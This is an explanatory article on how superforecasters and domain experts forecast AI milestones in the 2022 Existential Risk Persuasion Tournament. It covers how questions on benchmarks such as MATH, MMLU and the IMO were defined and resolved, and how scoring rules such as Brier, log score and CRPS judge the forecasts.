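# Superforecasters and domain experts on AI progress: scoring their forecasts after three years

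## The two groups and the 2022 tournament that compared them

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people estimated the probabilities of events that could shape or end humanity's future, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advances in artificial intelligence. Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists who had earned that label by forecasting accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The others were experts whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the two groups scored about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

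There are reasons to trust either group over the other. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped design the tournament, explained them to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but only over short horizons and in what Karger called "regular times". If AI moves so fast that only people at its frontier can follow it, that record may matter little, and it makes more sense to defer to the experts. Karger added that both groups could err in the same direction, so the truth need not lie between their forecasts.

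### Probability forecasts

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number from 0 to 100%. A number avoids the ambiguity of words like "high". Rodriguez remarked in the same interview that when people call the risk from AI "high", one may mean 2% and another 80%.

A single outcome can rarely refute a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives an election candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecaster had allowed a 30% chance of that. One event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated events. If those odds are right, about two of the events should happen, but there is about a one in eight chance that none will, so seeing none would not discredit the forecaster. Seven or more would happen only about once in 400 tries, so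 that result would mean the forecaster very probably had the odds wrong.

*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, describes a dispute in which neither side could prove its point because US intelligence agencies did not score their estimates systematically. Critics blame the agencies for inaccurate estimates, and many scholars and officials reply that the critics generalise from a handful of cases.

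Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite Mill and Keynes among those who doubt that a one-off event has a probability at all. They contrast this with the view that every event is unique in some way, so much depends on which similar events it is compared with. Tournament organisers can leave this dispute open, because they only need to find out whether some people's forecasts fit events better than other people's, and whether the same people keep doing well.

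### Superforecasters and domain experts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded the first large test of this kind, a series of tournaments held between 2011 and 2015. The programme, called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), aimed to find better ways of collecting and combining many people's judgments. IARPA chose five university and industry teams, according to *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, a Good Authority article by organisers of one of them, the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led that project at the University of Pennsylvania. It recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them who would win a foreign election, where the price of gold would stand or whether a country would see protests. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing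 superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the project's forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other four teams. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them to work together in elite teams. They then became more accurate, whereas people who had ranked high by luck should have slid back toward the average the next year, an effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. Mellers and co-authors concluded in 2017 that skill drove at least part of the superforecasters' success. The elite teams weaken this inference a little, since working in them may itself have made people more accurate. But Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found that individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time in the wider pool, after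 analysing more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years.

Superforecasters are identified by their scores on a particular kind of question. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's forecasts of AI risk with the institute's staff, warns that there is little evidence that their accuracy on such questions extends to technical fields such as AI, to long horizons, or to events unlike those of the past.

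A domain expert is someone chosen for knowledge of the subject, regardless of forecasting record. Karger called expertise "a very amorphous concept" and admitted to having no good definition. In most cases nobody has checked how well an AI expert forecasts. A contest between the groups therefore compares forecasting skill that was tested on other subjects with subject knowledge that may or may not improve forecasts.

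### Generalists against specialists before 2022

The two main grounds for believing that good generalists forecast better than specialists were both weaker than generally thought, but by 2022 many people interested in forecasting considered the question settled.

Many readers remember Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* as proof that well-informed generalists forecast as well as specialists. Leech and Yagudin, in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), remembered it that way too until they went back to it. The book's main experiment compared experts forecasting within their field with other experts, who also had doctorates, forecasting outside theirs. Tetlock called the second group "dilettantes" and defined the word only in the last appendix. Undergraduates, who are closer to what most people mean by a non-specialist, did far worse than the experts. Specialists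 do have some reason for humility when compared with formulas, since the Good Authority piece mentions a long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models even in their own fields.

The other support was a figure from the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, who wrote in November 2013 that the top forecasters in the IARPA project had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. People repeated the figure, usually as a claim about superforecasters and the CIA. It is unclear where Ignatius got it. The study that people cite for it, by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler note that fewer than a fifth of these had closed when the column appeared.

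Goldstein's team found that Good Judgment's best method had an average error score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the analysts, a difference of 34.7% before rounding. Lower scores are better. But the two groups differed in how their forecasts were combined as well as in who made them. The analysts had used a prediction market, in which participants trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as the group's probability. Good Judgment's figure came from a formula called "all surveys logit", which drew on a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The formula took the latest forecasts of selected people, gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological test results, and then moved the combined number toward 0 or 100%. This last step corrects for a known problem with averaging: when many people each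 hold a different part of the evidence, their average stays closer to the middle than all the evidence together would justify.

Leech and Yagudin asked how much of the 34.7% could be due to this formula. Good Judgment had also run a prediction market with similar volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. From these comparisons, the two reviewers concluded that the gap was probably due in part to aggregation. They could not say how large a part, because nobody had run the formula on the analysts' forecasts. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning formula after the results were in, though several other Good Judgment methods came within 2% of it.

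Good Judgment has since conceded that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. It does have one piece of evidence that the forecasters mattered as well as the formula that combined their forecasts. In the programme's fourth year, superforecasters traded in their own market, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and the best formula, "all surveys logit", on the same questions. If superforecasters in a simple market can match the formula that beat the analysts' market, they might well have beaten the analysts with equal tools. However, this argument combines results from two different years and two sets of questions, and failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

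The analysts also may not have been experts on what they were forecasting. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, observed that analysts specialise while the tournament's questions covered the whole world, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble. But Mandel (2019) noted in *Too soon to tell* that the analysts in the market had volunteered and were a small part of their profession, so they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues.

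Outside intelligence work, there was little evidence. Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The other studies were weaker tests, because some used experts who were not aiming only at accuracy and some had expert groups too small for a reliable combined forecast. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of these studies included no superforecasters. That is fair, but it also means that hardly anyone had tested the belief that superforecasters beat experts. On AI, the reviewers tentatively favored expertise. They put 40% on the view that it could help significantly in complex fields such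 as machine learning, and that it might be better to recruit competent practitioners who like forecasting.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT began in June 2022, three months after Leech and Yagudin published their review. Karger and Tetlock had applied for the grant in the summer of 2021, for reasons other than comparing generalists with specialists. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had published personal estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and COVID-19 had made such risks vivid, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what informed people thought. They also knew that ordinary forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to the subject. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), written with Pavel Atanasov, they noted that feedback on accuracy is slow and that short-run signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

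The organisers recruited experts by writing to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and asking them to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organisers wanted experts on each topic roughly in proportion to the number of questions about it, so they took more on AI than on climate change. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was a convenience sample of experts willing to commit four months to the project, and that he did not claim it represented experts in general.

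The expert sample was markedly skewed toward the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading danger to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by a reader in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Karger suspected some selection in other directions too. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

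Forecasting went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. The organisers formed separate teams of superforecasters and of experts, the latter mixed across fields, and the members discussed and revised their numbers.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

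Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. Karger, who read along as an administrator, found some exchanges excellent and compared others to a quarrel between ten-year-olds. In replies to the institute's announcement, several participants later complained about slow comment threads and teammates they knew only by anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback.

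Mixed teams suited a study of persuasion but complicated a comparison of accuracy, since by the end each group had heard the other's arguments. Too few people had recorded early forecasts on the shorter-run questions for the organisers to track who changed their forecasts, so they reported only final ones. On the long-run risks, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The groups probably had similarly little influence on each other's forecasts of AI milestones, in which case the final forecasts still show what each group believed, but the data can't confirm this.

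The organisers paid for accuracy in two ways. For questions due by 2030, they held back part of the grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. That does not work for 2050 or 2100, because few people will make an effort now for a small payment decades away, so for those dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded close predictions. Karger and co-authors had tried the method on three groups of 500 members of the public. The group predicting superforecasters' answers was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both did better than the group with no incentive. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned higher reciprocal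 scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small circle whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. This weakness does not affect the AI milestones that came due by 2025, which fell under the ordinary accuracy payments.

Participants could also earn money for being persuasive. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid bonuses to people who combined persuasive reasoning with good predictions of what others would forecast.

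Everyone had to answer the central questions on catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more; a few people answered all of them. The AI questions covered spending on the largest single AI experiment, scores on standard tests of mathematics and language understanding, and the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others covered hydrogen made from renewable electricity, the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy. The institute gives a total of 172 questions, presumably because it counts each target date separately.

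### Who answered the questions about AI

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these figures in its post on biological risk and repeated them in 2025. Another of its posts, by Hadshar, swaps the two numbers, but the table in that post shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI catastrophe and extinction, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

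About 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. Thirty of them answered the question on AI catastrophe and 29 answered the one on extinction, so even on compulsory questions superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by about three to one. On optional questions the imbalance could be much larger. A question about the most computing power used in any AI experiment drew 33 superforecasters, two AI experts and five experts from other fields, and the median of two forecasts is very weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cite 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Karger thought this was a serious problem for measuring how people changed their minds but a minor one for the final forecasts, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't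 have either.

Participants in the XPT could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In the IARPA tournaments, forecasters had updated their forecasts as news came in, and the winning formula used only the latest ones. In the XPT, a forecast about an AI result of July 2025 stayed fixed for almost three years, during the fastest run of public AI releases up to that time. Superforecasters had earned their title on questions that mostly closed much sooner.

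## How an AI milestone becomes a question that can be settled

Nobody can score the prediction "AI will be good at mathematics", because two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it has come true. A question writer has to replace it with a claim that has a measure, a closing date and a source for the answer, and has to say in advance who settles disagreements. Forecasters call the final ruling the question's resolution.

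### From a claim to a set of rules

For mathematics, the measure is often a benchmark, a fixed set of problems on which researchers test AI models. The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems for high-school students. It has five levels of difficulty and a test set of 5,000 problems, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. When it came out in 2021, models solved about 7% of the problems and an Olympiad gold medallist solved about 90%. The vague claim can become "an AI model will score at least 80% on MATH by 30 June 2024".

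That still leaves room for argument. A company might train a model on the test problems, or announce a score for a model that nobody outside can try. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, has a question with rules for such cases. It concerns MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and "SOTA" in its title means state of the art, the best result so far. The rules of Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* are as follows:

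- The answer is the highest score that any eligible model has reached by 30 June of each year.
- A model is ineligible if its developers trained it specifically on MMLU data.
- The developers need not release the model, but they must report its score in a published paper or through an official channel such as a company blog.
- If there is doubt about whether a result counts, a particular public leaderboard decides.

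Accepting company blogs gives a quick answer, at the price of taking the company's word for the score.

### The XPT's three benchmark questions

XPT participants forecast the best score any AI would reach on MATH and on MMLU in 2024 and in 2030 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create both benchmarks, had been commissioning similar forecasts since 2021.

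*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. It covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Most models of the time did little better than that, but the largest version of GPT-3 beat chance by almost 20 percentage points. On the MATH benchmark, a model must work out and write its own answer, so guessing scores almost nothing.

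The third benchmark, QuALITY, has multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. It tests whether a model can use a whole article or story when no single sentence contains the answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, models scored significantly higher on all three benchmarks than participants had expected.

The closing date matters a great deal because scores rose so fast during 2024. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result before 1 January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The result used to score the XPT must have been lower. Steinhardt reports that the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and that they left a 5% chance of anything above 95%, but the institute says they gave a 21.4% probability to the result that occurred. If their forecasts followed a roughly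 bell-shaped curve, the XPT's result was in the high 80s.

OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024. The XPT question therefore probably closed before then, most likely on 30 June 2024, the date Steinhardt used for his own forecasts for that year. A closing date at the end of 2024 or in mid-2025 fits these numbers only if the organisers used a source that left out o1. If the question had closed in December and o1 had counted, the experts would have given the actual outcome a probability of about 5%, and their forecast would have looked much worse.

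Questions about the same benchmark can also differ in when forecasts are made and how answers are scored. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (elifland, 2022) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score on QuALITY's harder questions by 1 January 2025. The answer was 69.7, well below the crowd's forecast of 80.6, so these forecasters overestimated progress, whereas the XPT's participants had underestimated it. The Metaculus users could revise their forecasts until the end of 2024, and their question used a different measure from the XPT's. SAT-style scoring deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, to cancel the gain from guessing. A model that answered everything would need about 77% right to score 69.7.

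### The Olympiad question

For the fourth question, XPT participants forecast the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students. Contestants solve six problems, each worth seven points, over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Only students can receive a medal, so the question is best read as requiring a score high enough for gold. The institute counts "gold-level performance" in July 2025 as the outcome.

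Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores that month, each with a model that solved five of the six problems. Google DeepMind worked with the IMO to have its result graded and certified, according to TechCentral's *AI wins gold at international maths olympiad*. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI tested an experimental model itself, without official grading. It reported that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, with the same two sessions and no tools or internet. Google DeepMind's certified result is enough to settle a question about the first AI to reach a gold-level score, even though OpenAI's result was not officially graded.

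Other questions set stricter conditions than the XPT's. The prediction market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required the AI to keep to the human time limits and reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. OpenAI's account of its test fits those terms, and Google DeepMind also reported that its model had finished within the limit. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open because neither company had released its model as open source. Forecasters there later put the likely date at August 2026. A question about a perfect score would have resolved in July 2026, when several AI systems earned all 42 points, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports. The XPT's participants thought a gold by 2025 very unlikely even under its looser conditions.

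### What can go wrong with a benchmark

Even with a clear measure and date, the reported score may not reflect the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The most familiar difficulty is that a model may have seen the test problems during training. Vals AI, a company that tests models, raised this doubt about MATH after the top models passed 90%, since the problems had been public for years. A rule against training on test data is hard to enforce from outside because companies rarely publish what they train on. The rule can still affect how a question is settled when a paper gives the details. For June 2023, Steinhardt accepted a MATH score of 69.6% from OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The same paper described a method that added about ten points, but it used training data that the rules excluded, so the higher score did not count.

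Whether a model may use tools can matter even more. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer programs. In replies to Steinhardt's post, one reader saw nothing in the Metaculus rules to exclude this. Another pointed to a comment from early 2022, posted under Barnett's separate question, that ruled out calculators. The second reader argued that a short program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, and that the people who had set the human scores had worked without calculators. Both positions are reasonable, and the gap between the two scores was almost 15 points. This should have been settled in the question text before anyone made a forecast.

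The question also has to specify how much computing a model may use. A model that can work longer, or try a problem many times and give its most frequent answer, will usually score higher, so "the best score" depends partly on how much a company will spend. Epoch AI sets such limits for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run programs for up to 30 seconds each and process at most a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. After 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer.

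FrontierMath also shows that an answer key can contain many more errors than a benchmark's maintainers expect. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be safe. On 12 June 2026 the maintainers released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12. A correct answer usually earns nothing if the key is wrong, so errors on this scale can make a high score impossible. A forecaster who gave a low probability to a 95% score could then be right because of errors in the key rather than the limits of AI.

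SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of fault. It consists of real bugs from open-source software. A model writes a fix for each bug, and automated tests check it. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the problems, which is where "Verified" comes from. But in February 2026 the company said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the score alone doesn't show how good a model is at fixing bugs. A forecasting question about the highest score on SWE-bench Verified would still have a definite answer, but it would be weaker evidence about programming ability than the question writer intended.

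Results can also change after someone has scored the forecasts. One question in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* was about the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The answer changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis was written, so a forecast of 73% would have gone from almost seven points too high to nearly exact. Waiting before ruling on a question gives time to catch such changes. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed to forecasts on 29 June 2025, and the ruling was scheduled for two months later.

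Finally, some people may know the answer before it is public. One XPT participant wrote under Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before its release. That was fair to the other participants and to OpenAI, but it means that on this question the tournament measured the views of people without inside information, and some of the best-informed AI experts have a lot of it.

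### Questions that a person or a panel decides

Some of the most important claims about AI have no agreed test. In one XPT question, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoided having to define AGI in the question, but participants had to forecast his standards and willingness to speak as well as the technology. Bostrom was born in 1973, so the 2100 version also needs a substitute judge.

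The forecasts suggest that this wording made a difference. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. A survey after the tournament defined AGI mainly as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, and there they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AI experts gave 46% and 20% respectively. If both questions concerned the same thing, the chance should be at least as high by 2070 as by 2050. The most natural explanation is that many participants expected Bostrom to accept something less than a full substitute for human labour. The two samples also differed, however, and only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, compared with 23 in the later survey.

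The organisers also tried to define advanced AI through tests. They asked when a single system would meet four conditions:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person.
2. It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
3. It does well on programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews.
4. It learns the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than about 100 hours of play.

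Settling the question with these four tests requires much less personal judgment, though "high competency" in the original wording leaves some. But somebody has to run all four tests on the same system. A company with a very capable model may see no reason to teach it an Atari game, so the question could stay open long after most people accept that advanced AI exists.

A panel can also estimate a quantity that nobody measures. For example, *Long list of AI questions* includes a question on whether AI will generate most of the design behind at least 15% of new US patents. Patent offices don't record this, so the answer would be the best estimate of a "resolution council". The council can use evidence that the question writer didn't anticipate, but forecasters have to guess how its members will weigh that evidence.

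The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. It used the panel's own judgement to settle one LEAP question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probability of each scenario, although the question had asked for percentages of panellists.

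Readers objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is an even chance of a dramatic breakthrough. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so her average forecast is 50%. Another expert sees no chance of a dramatic breakthrough and is sure that the evidence will be mixed and the panel will split evenly, so he also answers 50%. Nobody could tell from their answers that they disagree about the chance of a breakthrough. By 2 December the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

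The correction fixed the description of the result, but not a harder problem with the question. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One critic thought this far too ambitious for a slow scenario, while one of the report's authors said some respondents thought AI had already reached it in 2025. If people disagree this much about what AI can do today, a vote in 2030 will partly reflect the same disagreement. The author defended the format because a question with three scenarios is quick to answer and the institute can pay people for predicting the later vote. He added that no single question can serve every purpose, so LEAP also includes many questions with more objective answers.

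### What the measurable questions leave out

The XPT's questions on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad are all about tests with known answers, which are much easier to score than most work. A model can pass an exam without being able to run a project for a month, notice that its instructions are mistaken or persuade a hospital to use it. Two people might have given the same forecast for MATH in 2022 while disagreeing about whether AI would replace mathematicians. Their identical scores would not show who was right about that larger question, which is the one most people care about.

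Question writers can measure some of AI's effects outside the laboratory. About half of the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed was about matters such as cyberattacks, company revenue and public opinion. The XPT questions due in 2030 include the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These questions are closer to what people mean when they ask whether AI will transform the economy, and official statistics can settle them. However, many things besides AI affect these statistics. Labour force participation can fall because a population is ageing, and a forecaster who expected AI to push it down would still get credit.

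## How forecasts are scored once the outcome is known

Once the outcome of a question is known, the organisers need a formula to score each person's stated probability against it. They also have to announce the formula in advance, because people who are paid according to their scores will adapt their forecasts to it.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The most common formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

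Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A person who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) uses that score as a reference point when comparing AI models with human forecasters.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the kind that the XPT used for its bonuses, so honesty gives the best expected score. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, write this as a condition on expected loss. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports t. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − t)². Otherwise the score is t². The expected score is therefore

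p(1 − t)² + (1 − p)t² = (t − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's reported probability, p, affects only the (t − p)² term of the expected score, where t is the probability they believe. That term is zero when p equals t and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% worsens it to 0.30.

Some reasonable scoring formulas reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the organisers scored people by the distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who believed an event had a 70% chance would expect a score of 0.42 from forecasting 70% and 0.30 from forecasting 100%, so the rule would push people towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. Awarding a prize only for first place can also encourage exaggerated forecasts, even with the Brier score, because they give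 a better chance of finishing first.

Nane and Cooke, who reviewed scoring rules for expert judgment, distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. Many rules are proper, meaning they encourage honesty, but they can score the same honest forecasts quite differently.

### Two forecasters and one milestone

Suppose two people forecast when AI will reach some milestone. Forecaster A gives it a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2035. Forecaster B gives 2%, 20% and 50% for the same years. AI reaches the milestone in 2025.

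On the 2025 date alone, A's Brier score is (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, and B's is 0.96, which is only 19% worse.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the penalty is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A's penalty is 2.30 and B's is 3.91, which is 70% higher.

The gap looks so different because the Brier score cannot exceed 1, and both forecasters were close to that limit. A missed by 90 percentage points and B by 98. The log penalty has no upper limit, and the difference between two penalties depends on the ratio of the forecasts. A thought the event five times as likely as B did, so their penalties differ by ln(5), or 1.61. Forecasts of 50% and 10% would have produced the same difference in log penalties, but Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.81.

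Whether 10% and 2% are close depends on what the forecast is for. An insurer who priced a one-in-ten risk as one in fifty would soon go bankrupt, and the log score reflects this better. However, it also lets a single answer dominate a person's record. A forecast of 0.1% for something that then happens gets a penalty of 6.91, three times A's, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty.

Errors in settling questions make this worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when some questions are settled wrongly, forecasters can improve their log scores by keeping their forecasts away from 0 and 100%. If the organisers rule wrongly on 2% of questions, a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 0.1% chance has an expected log penalty of about 0.15, and could lower it to 0.10 by saying 2%. Under the Brier score, the same change would lower the expected penalty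 by only 0.0004.

Satopää and colleagues point out that two proper scoring rules can disagree about who forecast better. Suppose forecaster A gives 10% and forecaster B gives 2% to each of 18 milestones, and exactly one happens. B's Brier scores add up to 0.97 and A's to 0.98, so B wins narrowly. The log penalties add up to 4.26 for B and 4.09 for A, so A wins. B did slightly better than A on each of the 17 milestones that did not happen and much worse on the one that did, and the log score gives that one more weight.

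*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures it by sorting forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill, since a person who gives every event the overall average rate can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts, because a few milestones would leave most of the bins empty.

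### Scoring a whole distribution

The scores so far do not include A's and B's forecasts for 2030 and 2035. A milestone reached in 2025 has also been reached by those later dates, so the outcome is 1 for each date. A's squared errors are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, which add up to 1.10. B's are 0.96, 0.64 and 0.25, which add up to 1.85.

The sum of squared errors depends on how late a forecaster placed the rest of the probability. Someone who gave A's 10% for 2025 but B's 20% and 50% for the later dates would tie with A on both earlier measures. Their sum would be 1.70, much nearer to B's than to A's, because they expected a far longer wait if the milestone did not come by 2025.

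The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for every possible date instead of three:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to a result at or below x, and y is the actual result. 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or above y, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds x, as *DistPred* (2024) explains. It can be used for forecasts of benchmark scores as well as dates. The CRPS is in the units of the question, such as years or percentage points, and lower is better.

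According to *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products* (2026), the CRPS of a forecast that gives a single value with no uncertainty is that value's distance from the truth. A forecast of just "2030" would therefore score five years. A's median date was also 2030, but A scores better because A put some probability on earlier dates. If A's and B's probabilities rise in straight lines between the dates they gave, the years from 2025 to 2035 contribute 3.2 years to A's score and 6.1 to B's.

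Neither forecaster gave probabilities for the years after 2035, so the analyst has to assume how the remaining probability is distributed. B had half left. Spreading it evenly up to 2045 adds 0.8 years to B's score, and spreading it evenly up to 2100 adds 5.4. The same forecast from B would therefore score about 7 years under the first assumption and 11.5 under the second.

Many surveys avoid part of this problem by fixing the probabilities and asking for the values. A participant might state the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of next year's best benchmark score. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, score such answers with the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. For a percentile α that the forecaster puts at q, when the actual result is x, the loss is

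α(x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − α)(q − x) if x is below q

For the 75th percentile, the loss is 0.75 for each point by which the result exceeds the forecast and 0.25 for each point by which it falls short. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the forecast is a value that the result has a 75% chance of staying below. For a median, the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the result. A's median of 2030 was five years too late, which gives a loss of 2.5 years, and B's median of 2035 was ten years too late, which gives a loss of 5.

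| Rule | A | B | B's score relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 2025 only | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.2 times |
| Log penalty, 2025 only | 2.30 | 3.91 | 1.7 times |
| Squared errors, three dates | 1.10 | 1.85 | 1.7 times |
| Quantile loss on the median, in years | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 times |

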